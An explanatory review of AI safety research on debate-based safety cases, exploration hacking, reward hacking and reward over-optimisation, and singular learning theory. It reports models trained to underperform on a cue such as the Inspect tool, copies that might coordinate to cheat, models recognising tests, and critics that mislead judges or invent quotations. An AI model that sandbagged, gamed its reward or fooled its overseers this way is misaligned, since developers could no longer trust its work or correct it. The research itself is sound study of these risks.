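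The imaginary system does AI research inside a company and is somewhat better at it than people. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, and get back something like a research paper that would have taken people a week or two. They then reset the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data or a misleading experiment. Another copy of the system discusses ideas with staff but cannot run code. This copy needs a separate safety argument because it might manipulate the people it talks to.

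### Four claims about a research agent

Buhl and colleagues treat honesty as giving correct answers, and ask the developer to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. Training continues during deployment and keeps that share below a slightly larger figure, ε.
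4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The table shows what would support each one.

| Claim | What the developer has to show | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good strategies exist that are not too expensive to compute | Theorem |
| 1 | Training has settled down | Measurement: extra training brings little, and outputs look reasonable |
| 1 | It has settled near the right equilibrium, with no debater holding back | Missing |
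| 2 | A short debate gives nearly the same answer as an exhaustive one | Theorem |
| 2 | An exhaustive debate would find the truth | Informal theory, with known exceptions |
| 2 | Judges make few systematic mistakes | Measurement: trial debates on questions with known answers |
| 2 | Small errors do not change the conclusion | Missing |
| 3 | Retraining keeps up with changes in the questions | Theorem for simple learners only, and checks on the set-up |
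| 4 | Sabotage takes more wrong actions than the system can make | Expert analysis of the threats, and a calculation |

For claim 1, Buhl and colleagues mention one piece of theory about whether training can find the equilibrium. Efficient methods can solve games in which one player moves first and the other responds, if the game is small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence because debate between language models is far too large to write out that way.

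Nobody can check the system's hardest answers directly, so Claim 2 relies on a comparison with an exhaustive debate, in which the debaters would follow every possible argument and counterargument to its end and a judge would rule on each. Such a debate would be far too long to run, but the prover-estimator theorem relates a short debate to it. The theorem does not show that the exhaustive debate would reach the truth. An experienced researcher may know that an experiment will fail without having an argument that a judge could follow. A dishonest debater might also switch between two meanings of a word, as in the human debates. Cross-examination prevented this there, but prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so the problem can recur.

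Training needs more verdicts than people can give, so a language model imitates human judges. The developer must therefore show that people rarely make systematic mistakes and that the model imitates them faithfully instead of colluding with the debaters. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the system learns to exploit systematic ones.

To support claim 3, the developer holds debates about every answer and action during deployment and keeps retraining on the results. As an extra check on the finished paper, another version of the model debates it n times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a one in ten chance of passing a false paper, the paper would pass five debates in a row only once in 100,000 times. But the same simulated judge rules on every debate, so a false claim that reliably fools the judge would pass them all.

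### Ten errors in ten thousand decisions

Claims 3 and 4 depend on the setting being low-stakes. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, defined this as a setting where no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let D be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to at most some constant times

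D × k × √T.

This is called a *regret bound*. If D, k and the constant are all 1, the shortfall after 10,000 decisions is at most 100, as if 1% of the decisions had gone as badly as possible. After a million decisions it is at most 1,000, or 0.1%. The average harm per decision keeps falling because the system learns from its mistakes. That is reassuring only if D × k is small compared with everything at stake, because a system that could ruin the company in one step might never get the chance to learn.

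The proof requires a perfect training objective and a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks. Christiano still expects something similar to hold for them, because difficulties in training should hold back aligned and unaligned models alike. Debate is not a perfect objective either, and Buhl and colleagues therefore add a second term:

D × k × √T + D × ε′ × T.

More experience never removes the errors that debate fails to penalise, so the new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With ε′ at 0.1%, it adds 10 after 10,000 decisions, 1,000 after a million and 100,000 after 100 million, when the original term is only 10,000.

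Suppose the research agent makes 10,000 decisions while preparing a paper and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which is ten errors. Suppose also that 100 of the decisions determine the paper's main result, and that faking the result would take five wrong decisions among those 100. If the ten errors fall at random, the chance that five or more are among those 100 is about one in 46 million. But an agent that chooses where to err can put five of its ten errors there.

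Buhl and colleagues hope that judges are less likely to miss serious errors than trivial ones, but their argument assumes that every error does as much harm as it can. The developer then has to show that sabotage would take more wrong decisions than the system can make in one run. In this example, ε would have to be below 0.05%.

Even that may not be enough, since ε is an average. Over 100 runs the agent makes a million decisions, and a rate of 0.04% allows 400 errors. A model that behaved perfectly in 99 runs could make all 400 in the remaining one. Resetting the datacentre stops the runs from passing messages to each other, but Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same model might coordinate without messages. For example, they could all cheat only when a certain topic comes up. Christiano raised a related worry, that a situation could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of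 which people understood.

### Exploration hacking

The largest gap is in claim 1. A model might never make a certain counterargument if it predicted that training would reinforce it. Its opponent would then not learn to answer that counterargument, the rewards would level off, and the run would appear to have converged.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that language models can resist training in this way if first taught to. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to do badly on certain tasks, then tried to recover its abilities with reinforcement learning. One version wrote bugs into its code whenever a task loaded Inspect, a tool that UK AISI developed for safety evaluations. It passed about 65% of the tests without this cue and 20% with it. Rewarding it for passing barely changed the 20% pass rate, although a version with less of the initial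 training did recover.

The effect of training depended heavily on the model's strategy. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model that tried to pick wrong answers went from 25% to over 50% correct under training, while a model that always picked the shortest answer didn't improve. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones, so it has no effect when every attempt is the same.

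This weakens one of the measurements in the table. Rewards level off both when debaters reach equilibrium and when a debater refuses to explore, so a plateau is almost no evidence for one explanation over the other (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Jang and colleagues also describe a subtler kind of exploration hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn high rewards while avoiding the behaviour its developers want, so the reward curve would look entirely normal.

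Buhl and colleagues suggest several other sources of evidence:

- sample a trusted model many times and keep its best attempt, which gives a minimum reward that a stronger model should be able to reach;
- train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring;
- freeze Alice and train Bob further, to see whether her reward falls;
- examine the network's internals, for instance with tools from singular learning theory.

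Requiring a debater to perform at least as well as a trusted model would catch crude underperformance, but it would miss a debater that beats the trusted model while withholding one important counterargument. Training Bob against a frozen Alice could reveal that counterargument, unless Bob is a copy of the same model and avoids it too. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that the developer will need new methods for examining the model's internals.

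The models in Jang and colleagues' study were fairly easy to catch. Another language model could usually spot them from their answers, and adding random noise to their weights briefly improved their scores. Training on good examples, even from a smaller model, also restored their coding ability within about 100 steps. But someone had to select those examples, which would be difficult for debates on questions that people cannot answer. The models also wrote in their private reasoning that they planned to underperform. In separate tests, current frontier models sometimes reasoned about holding back when they learned enough about their training, but rarely did so.

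### Which arguments would fail together?

Buhl and colleagues suggest supplementing the argument from debate with two others, one based on the system's internals and one on its behaviour, including its behaviour in *honeypots*, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. They write that by combining independent arguments, a developer might make a decent case "even if each individual argument has flaws". This is right as arithmetic, so the strength of the combined case depends on how independent the arguments are.

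The debate argument requires all four of its claims to hold, so they are not separate argument legs. If each claim is 90% likely and they are independent, the argument holds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Here a shared assumption helps, raising the probability to 90% if the claims are either all true or all false.

For separate legs the effect is the opposite. Suppose there is a 34% chance that the debate argument is flawed and a 30% chance that the argument from behaviour is. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is about 10%. Now suppose that 15 percentage points of each figure come from a single possibility, that the model recognises when people are testing or training it and acts accordingly. The chance that both fail is then about 18%, and the developer cannot bring it below 15% by improving the other parts of the arguments.

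That possibility is realistic. Jang and colleagues list awareness of being in training as the first thing a model needs for exploration hacking, and similar awareness would help it recognise a honeypot. Human judgement is another shared assumption. People judge the debates to set the rewards, during both training and deployment, and they may also judge whether the system behaved well in a test. The developer can remove human judgement from the tests by using honeypots whose outcome a computer can record, such as whether the agent tried to copy its own weights.

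An argument from the model's internals seems the most independent of the proposed arguments, because it does not rely on behavior that could be deliberately misleading. But if the developer also uses the tools for inspecting internals to rule out exploration hacking, one flaw in those tools would undermine both arguments. The proposed arguments could therefore support one another, but they share more assumptions than is apparent from the list. A developer would have to decide in advance which evidence to reserve for each argument.

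### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Google DeepMind has run the strongest test of debate training so far, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model acts as the judge and provides the rewards. *Reward hacking* means earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. According to the paper, debate before 2025 mostly helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, and results without this advantage were mixed. In the new experiment, the judge sees all the information.

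They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The team knew the correct answers, but in the main runs used them only to measure progress.

In the comparison runs, Alice solved problems alone and was rewarded for convincing the judge. Alice soon learned to convince the judge with wrong solutions, so reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained remarks imitating the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

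In the debate runs, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique of each solution and received the share of the reward that Alice did not. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not later decline, compared with a peak of 72.6% for Alice alone and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. This stability matters more than the two-point gain over Alice alone, because a developer who did not know the answers could not tell when to stop training.

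This took careful rule-making. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, which impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge by default. They describe another team's concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

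A developer who needed only accurate solutions might accept a lying critic. Buhl and colleagues' argument requires an honest one, because it also relies on debate to check the finished paper, and staff need that verdict to be correct. One DeepMind result is discouraging for this use of debate. Bob learned to judge solutions well when the team rewarded him for judging them correctly himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, even though he was arguing for the truth.

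When the judge could not reason before answering, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge believed him. Letting Alice reply improved the verdicts, even though both debaters argued badly, and brought her accuracy almost back to what it was with the normal judge.

For claim 1, Kenton and colleagues matched each Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and Alice at about 40%, and they saw no clear cycling. These matches are more informative than a flat reward curve, which two players can also produce by improving at the same pace. But all the versions came from the same run, so if they all avoided some strategy, the matches would not reveal a weakness to it.

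They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes mentioning the instruction in her solution, but training overrode the instruction and her accuracy recovered to nearly its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, and Jang and colleagues' results support that. On one set of programming tasks, a model instructed to underperform recovered within 100 training steps, while a model trained to underperform kept underperforming for more than 500.

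### Does the critic need training?

The prover-estimator theorem protects against lies only if Bob's replies are close to the best possible. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, tested whether improving the critic makes a difference. The group used *best-of-n* selection to imitate training, generating many attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one.

For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. Instead of training Alice and Bob, the experiment selected Alice's best-performing solutions and Bob's most damaging critiques. With 20 replies to each critique, each question took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500.

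On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the selected solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding one ordinary critique fixed this. Arcadia Alignment detected no further gain from choosing the most damaging critique instead. Allowing a reply helped on programming problems and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues found the reverse in preliminary runs, where an untrained critic did no better than no critic at all. One possible explanation is that best-of-n selection only chooses among answers the model already gives, so the model cannot learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others, the way Alice learned to imitate the judge. An untrained critic may be enough against an occasional misleading answer but still fail against an opponent that keeps learning. Arcadia Alignment say that their method cannot capture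 learning across questions and that they could have missed a small benefit in their sample, so their result is not much evidence against training the critic.

### When a critic helps the judge

A critic can improve training only if its arguments improve the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether they do, working at Palaestra Research and without training any models. A strong model answered a question, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was right. In one version, called *consultancy*, the strong model defended its answer with no critic. In the other, a critic also assessed the answer and could agree or disagree with it.

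Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), covers eight combinations of models and subjects. Debate beat consultancy in five, raising the judge's accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points, and made no clear difference in the other three. Accuracy improved mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. Replies after the critic's opening statement added almost nothing.

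Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only above a threshold of capability, where the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge is good enough to check what the critic says. Weaker judges tended to summarise the critic instead of checking it. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20B as judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic.

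The threshold depends on the task as well as the models, since the pair that includes gpt-oss-20B gained nothing on programming but five points on mathematics. The gain on mathematics also depends on what debate is compared with. On a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, this pair's judge scored 0.682 after consultancy, 0.746 after debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The one-sided defence in consultancy had misled the judge, and debate only brought its score back to about where it was without arguments. The strongest pairs did score higher with debate than with the solution alone.

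Better judges also relied heavily on the critic. A larger Qwen judge was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent judging is "rubber stamping", and that a judge and critic from the same family may share blind spots. If so, the critic and the judge's own check are not independent evidence. One reader objected that a critic that is free to agree is part of a grading procedure, not an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their set-up is not adversarial and say it does not test Buhl and colleagues' full argument.

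### What a failed run refutes

None of these experiments used prover-estimator debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used it on questions about long reading passages, and training did not lead to honest play. The experiments used Llama models with 1 billion parameters, and also tried 3 billion and 8 billion. A stronger language model took the place of the human who checks the last subclaim.

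In the main run of up to 100 rounds of training, Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and his probabilities did not reliably improve. Alice's reward stayed mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from her starting point stayed almost flat. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and Bob's estimates were all near 50%. The larger models did no better, though the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

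Guan and Hou say that this does not refute prover-estimator debate, and they list the theorem's conditions that their models failed to meet. The theorem applies only if Bob estimates well, Alice's arguments are stable, both play close to their best and the final check is reliable. None of these conditions held, so the result cannot contradict the theorem. An experiment would contradict it only by meeting all the conditions and still finding that Alice profits from lies, which would mean that the proof contained a mistake.

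The failures Guan and Hou report are more plausibly evidence against the bridging assumption that ordinary training brings language models close to equilibrium. Guan and Hou argue that the failures are structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also blame small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards. They updated Alice only once every five rounds, and a model that has barely changed is weak evidence of where further training would take it.

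Guan and Hou also used different rewards from the theorem, where Bob loses whatever Alice wins. They trained Bob to match the checker's verdicts on subclaims and rewarded Alice partly for reaching correct answers. They planned to compare the results with simpler methods, such as training a model to answer directly, but report a comparison only with untrained models. Testing direct training would have helped show whether the failure came from the debate itself or from the implementation, because a faulty implementation would probably have made direct training fail too.

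This run's failure is only weak evidence against the bridging assumption, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a run this limited would fail 95% of the time if training can bring large models close to equilibrium, and every time if it cannot. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which moves someone from even odds to about 51% that the assumption is false. If a well-prepared run would fail only 20% of the time when the assumption is true, the ratio would be 5, and its failure would move someone from even odds to about 83%.

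Guan and Hou's plan for future work would produce such a run. They would first make sure that the final check is reliable and that Alice's subclaims follow from her claims. Next they would train Bob alone until his probabilities were accurate, then train the two together. If each stage worked and joint training still failed, that would be strong evidence against the assumption, at least for that kind of training. Researchers need to set these tests in advance. Otherwise they can excuse every failure by pointing to a condition that did not hold, and developers will never learn anything about a real system from the theorem.

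The successes are limited evidence for the same reason. Kenton and colleagues' debaters produced no subclaims or probabilities, and the judge saw the whole solution. Their result supports the general idea that a trained opponent can keep a weaker judge's rewards useful, but it does not test whether the prover-estimator theorem applies to language models. A developer using Buhl and colleagues' argument today could not cite a successful run of the protocol to support claim 1.

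## Reward over-optimisation: a conditional theorem and measured reward errors

The judge that DeepMind's debaters learned to mislead supplied a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for what a system's designers want. Developers train most chat models on a proxy too. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a *reward model* to predict those choices, and then train the language model to score well on it. The *true reward* is how good an answer is by the designers' standards, which nobody can measure for every answer. To limit the damage when the proxy and true rewards differ, developers often penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The alignment claim is that hard training on the proxy, with this penalty, will not ruin the true quality of the model's answers.

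The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*. For each answer the trained model gives, one works out how many times more likely the trained model is to give it than the original was, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results. A model that only gives answers from the original's top 1% has drifted by ln 100, or about 4.6 units, called *nats*. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − λ × KL divergence,

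where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### The measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes during training on a proxy. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and tracked the gold model's score.

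The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy preferred "A sponge". Out of 100, it preferred one about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions do not follow the trend neatly, but the averages fit two simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score is

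- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The values of α and β differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, α is how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β is how strongly further optimisation reverses the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but not for very long answers. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

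The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a drift of 4 nats. Choosing the best of n answers causes a drift of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about n = 150. The gain at the peak is 1, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives d = 3 and a gain of 0.75, and choosing from 24 million gives d = 4 and no gain. The reinforcement-learning curve also turns down, at d = e^(α/β − 1).

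Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. A follow-up paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model.

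Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty did not improve the gold score at any given amount of drift and had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this finding may depend on their settings. A penalty that acts this way helps only if it stops training near the peak gold score, and a developer needs gold scores to know where that peak is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent large training runs have no penalty, and describes the penalty as a hedge that "does not repair the proxy itself".

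### A theorem with two branches

The curves show that over-optimisation happens but not when to expect it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) addresses this question by modelling the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The answer depends on how common very large errors are. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if, for every k > 0, the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−kx), and *light-tailed* otherwise.

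They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy achieves as high an average proxy reward as you like with as little drift as you like. Such a policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time but occasionally gives an answer with a very high proxy reward. Suppose it gives answers with proxy reward above t with probability 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average. The table shows how much drift this requires for three kinds of tail.

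| Score t | How often the policy exceeds it | Drift if the tail shrinks like 1/x³ (heavy) | Drift if it shrinks like e^(−x) (light) | Drift if scores are normal (light) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise the average proxy reward with negligible drift by giving rarer and more extreme answers. A small drift can change the average of a light-tailed reward only slightly. So if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no drift must have almost the same average true reward as the original model, and the extra proxy reward is nearly all error.

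The theorem's other branch is more encouraging. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty towards zero raises the average true reward without limit. Normal distributions show why. If the true reward has variance 4 and the error has variance 1, an answer that scores 10 points above average has an expected true reward 8 points above average. With a heavy-tailed error, a very high score is almost always due to one huge error, so it is weak evidence of quality.

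Kwa and colleagues checked this with simulated rewards, choosing the best of up to 65,536 samples. When the errors were normally distributed, the true reward kept rising. With most of the heavy-tailed errors they tried, it rose and then fell, with the decline usually starting between 100 and 1,000 samples. They also trained a small language model with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Despite a drift penalty, the model ended up repeating "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion.

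The theorem proves that bad policies with little drift exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed λ, reward and drift will both keep growing, and the true reward may grow too. They are more worried about developers who adjust λ to hold the drift at a target. Once the average score is high, the way to raise it further with the least drift is to make the rare exploits more extreme and let the quality of ordinary outputs fall.

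### Measuring the tail

The theorem's two branches differ in the tail of the error distribution, so a developer needs to measure that tail to know which branch applies. A reward model's average accuracy would not help much, because rare, enormous errors hardly affect it.

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random text. They also used Starling to score 16,000 answers written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They then compared the sorted scores with those expected from normal and exponential distributions, and applied the *Hill estimator*, which measures how heavy the tail is from the highest few scores. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should stabilise as one includes more scores.

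The scores of Llama's answers looked approximately normal, and the Hill estimate did not settle. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, but they matter less because training does not start from a model that writes random text. These scores measure the proxy reward, not the error, which nobody can observe directly. The errors are probably light-tailed too, since heavy-tailed errors would have to cancel out equally extreme true rewards.

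Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the team also searched for text that Starling would score too highly. The best text they found scored only a little higher than normal answers, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would drift 13.35 nats from Llama to gain about 0.026 in reward. With the same drift, a policy could always give answers from the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's own.

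A reward model with a limit on input length can score only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues treat the tail as heavy if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range of possible scores. This bridging assumption is reasonable as long as that range extends to scores that would distort training.

### When errors depend on quality

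The measurement suggests that the theorem's encouraging case applies, yet Gao and colleagues had seen the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors are not independent of true quality. The same features that lead a proxy to overrate some answers most may also make those answers bad. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

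It is easy to see how dependence could spoil the result. In an example adapted from a footnote in their paper, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exactly right about any answer more than one point from average, and for all others it makes normal errors with variance 4. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But among answers that score above 5, mediocre ones with lucky errors outnumber excellent ones by nearly 19,000 to 1. However hard one selects, the average true reward levels off. (The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

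The theorem about heavy tails does not assume that the true reward and the error are independent, and some kinds of dependence are easy to analyse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if the two are jointly normal, and the true reward varies more than the error, harder selection still raises the true reward whatever the correlation. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a version of the work posted on the forum LessWrong, therefore went too far in claiming that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing".

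If the error varies more than the true reward, a negative correlation between them can make true reward fall as proxy reward rises. For example, if the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, true reward falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward. But when the two are jointly normal, this relationship is a straight line, so it cannot produce the rise and then fall seen in the gold scores. To produce that pattern, the relationship between error and true reward would have to change as optimisation proceeds.

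Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example where a thinner tail is worse. The error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to occur on answers with low true reward. As one selects for a higher proxy score m, the true reward shrinks towards its minimum of zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. Going from m = 10 to m = 100 cuts the true reward by a factor of 100 if b is 3 and by a factor of 10,000 if b is 5, so a developer who measured only the tail would wrongly prefer the proxy with b = 5.

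Recent work on *rubrics* provides a cleaner test on current models. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a language model judges the answer to meet. This reward has a maximum, so it cannot be heavy-tailed. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on health questions with a small model as judge. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell, partly because the small judge gave credit for information missing from the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern on questions unlike those in training.

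*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one way this can happen. In the rubrics it examined, 90.2% of the weight was for including something in the answer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and omission criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

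Limiting the reward therefore rules out the theorem's catastrophic branch but does not ensure that the safe one applies. If the proxy has a maximum and true quality does not, the proxy must underrate the best answers by a growing amount as quality rises, so its errors cannot be independent of quality. Neither branch then applies, and the developer has to measure how quality changes at high proxy scores. Gao and colleagues' curves show this, but measuring it requires a judge more reliable than the proxy. For example, if people and the gold model both overrate confident-sounding answers, the curve will not reveal the error.

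### Where the samples run out

Even the tail is hard to measure at its extreme, because a sample can easily miss rare errors. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers exploits a flaw that produces enormous scores. A sample of 16,000 answers would contain none of them 98.4% of the time, so finding none favours the absence of such a flaw by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.02. Yet training could make the model give only these answers with a drift of 13.8 nats. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to the sampled scores would not reveal the flaw, because the scores it produces would not follow the same pattern.

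Training also concentrates on the region with the fewest samples. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the effect of a faulty proxy depends mainly on its errors about the best answers. Their formula assumes that the proxy scores each answer by its rank among the original model's answers, from 0 to 1. With a λ of 0.1, 63% of the trained model's answers come from the 10% that the proxy ranks highest, and with a λ of 0.02, over 99% do. In their calculations, a proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly was almost as good as a perfect one at moderate drift, while a proxy that was wrong about the top answers eventually made the model worse.

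*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) showed that optimisation, which can search further than sampling, can find meaningless text that current reward models score extremely highly. This makes the failure of Kwa and colleagues' search less reassuring, just as a failed attack on an encryption scheme is less reassuring once a stronger attack succeeds. But it does not prove that the tails are heavy in the theorem's sense, because a policy is penalised for using text that the original model would almost never write.

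Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied how the tail of the reward distribution changes during training. They agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model under a KL penalty to exploit a recent reward model with meaningless text, the upper tail of the reward model's scores became heavier. A separate reward model's ratings of the same outputs rose and then fell. The set-up was artificial, since the target reward model saw the answers without the questions, but it still shows that scores sampled before training may not represent those that training later produces.

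They propose replacing the KL divergence with a *Rényi divergence*. KL averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. The order-2 Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average, so a few very large increases dominate it. For the heavy tail in the table above, the policy that exceeds a score of 1,000 would have a Rényi divergence of 11.5 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15. For the policy that exceeds a million, the values would be 18.4 and 0.0003. In experiments with artificially stretched rewards, the gold score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. This is a sensible fix for heavy tails, but it is less clear that it would help with a light-tailed proxy whose errors depend on quality.

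### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a formal model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal. With M comparisons and a drift of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

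σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Drifting further than the logarithm allows cannot raise this limit, and risks over-optimisation. For 300,000 comparisons, that point is at most 13.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of up to 4 billion. As they raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. Under this rule, adding data raises the peak score slowly, because 500 times as many comparisons increase √(log M) by only 40%.

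The good fit is weaker support for the formal model than it looks. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. The gold scores were not normal on the four prompts the team checked, so the prediction held even though one of its assumptions failed. The team's largest selection, the best of 8,192 answers, corresponds to a drift of only 8 nats, so they did not test drifts beyond 13.3 nats, where, according to the theorem, 300,000 comparisons are no longer enough.

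## Singular learning theory: a theory used to measure training

Researchers use singular learning theory because it defines a number, the *learning coefficient*, that reflects how complex a solution a neural network has found. They can estimate this number throughout training, and they hope it will reveal changes inside the network that test scores miss. Unlike the theorems about debate and reward models, which give guarantees under certain conditions, the theory guarantees nothing about a neural network. Much of the work comes from Timaeus, some of whose members went on to found Resolution.

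### Fit against complexity

Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory over more than two decades, mostly for *Bayesian* learning. A Bayesian learner never settles on one setting of a network's weights. It starts with a probability for every possible setting, and each data point shifts probability towards the settings that predicted it well. After n data points, the probability near a given solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the *free energy*:

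F ≈ nL + λ log n.

L is the solution's average loss per data point, λ is its learning coefficient and log is the natural logarithm. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F, so it trades accuracy against complexity.

The second term comes from measuring volume. With n data points, a learner can't distinguish weight settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. A solution therefore counts together with all the settings around it within that margin, and their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to (1/n)^λ. If the data determine all d of a model's weights, λ is d/2. In neural networks it is usually much smaller, because many changes to the weights leave the output the same. For example, if the output depends on two weights only through their sum, λ is 1/2 instead of 1, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged.

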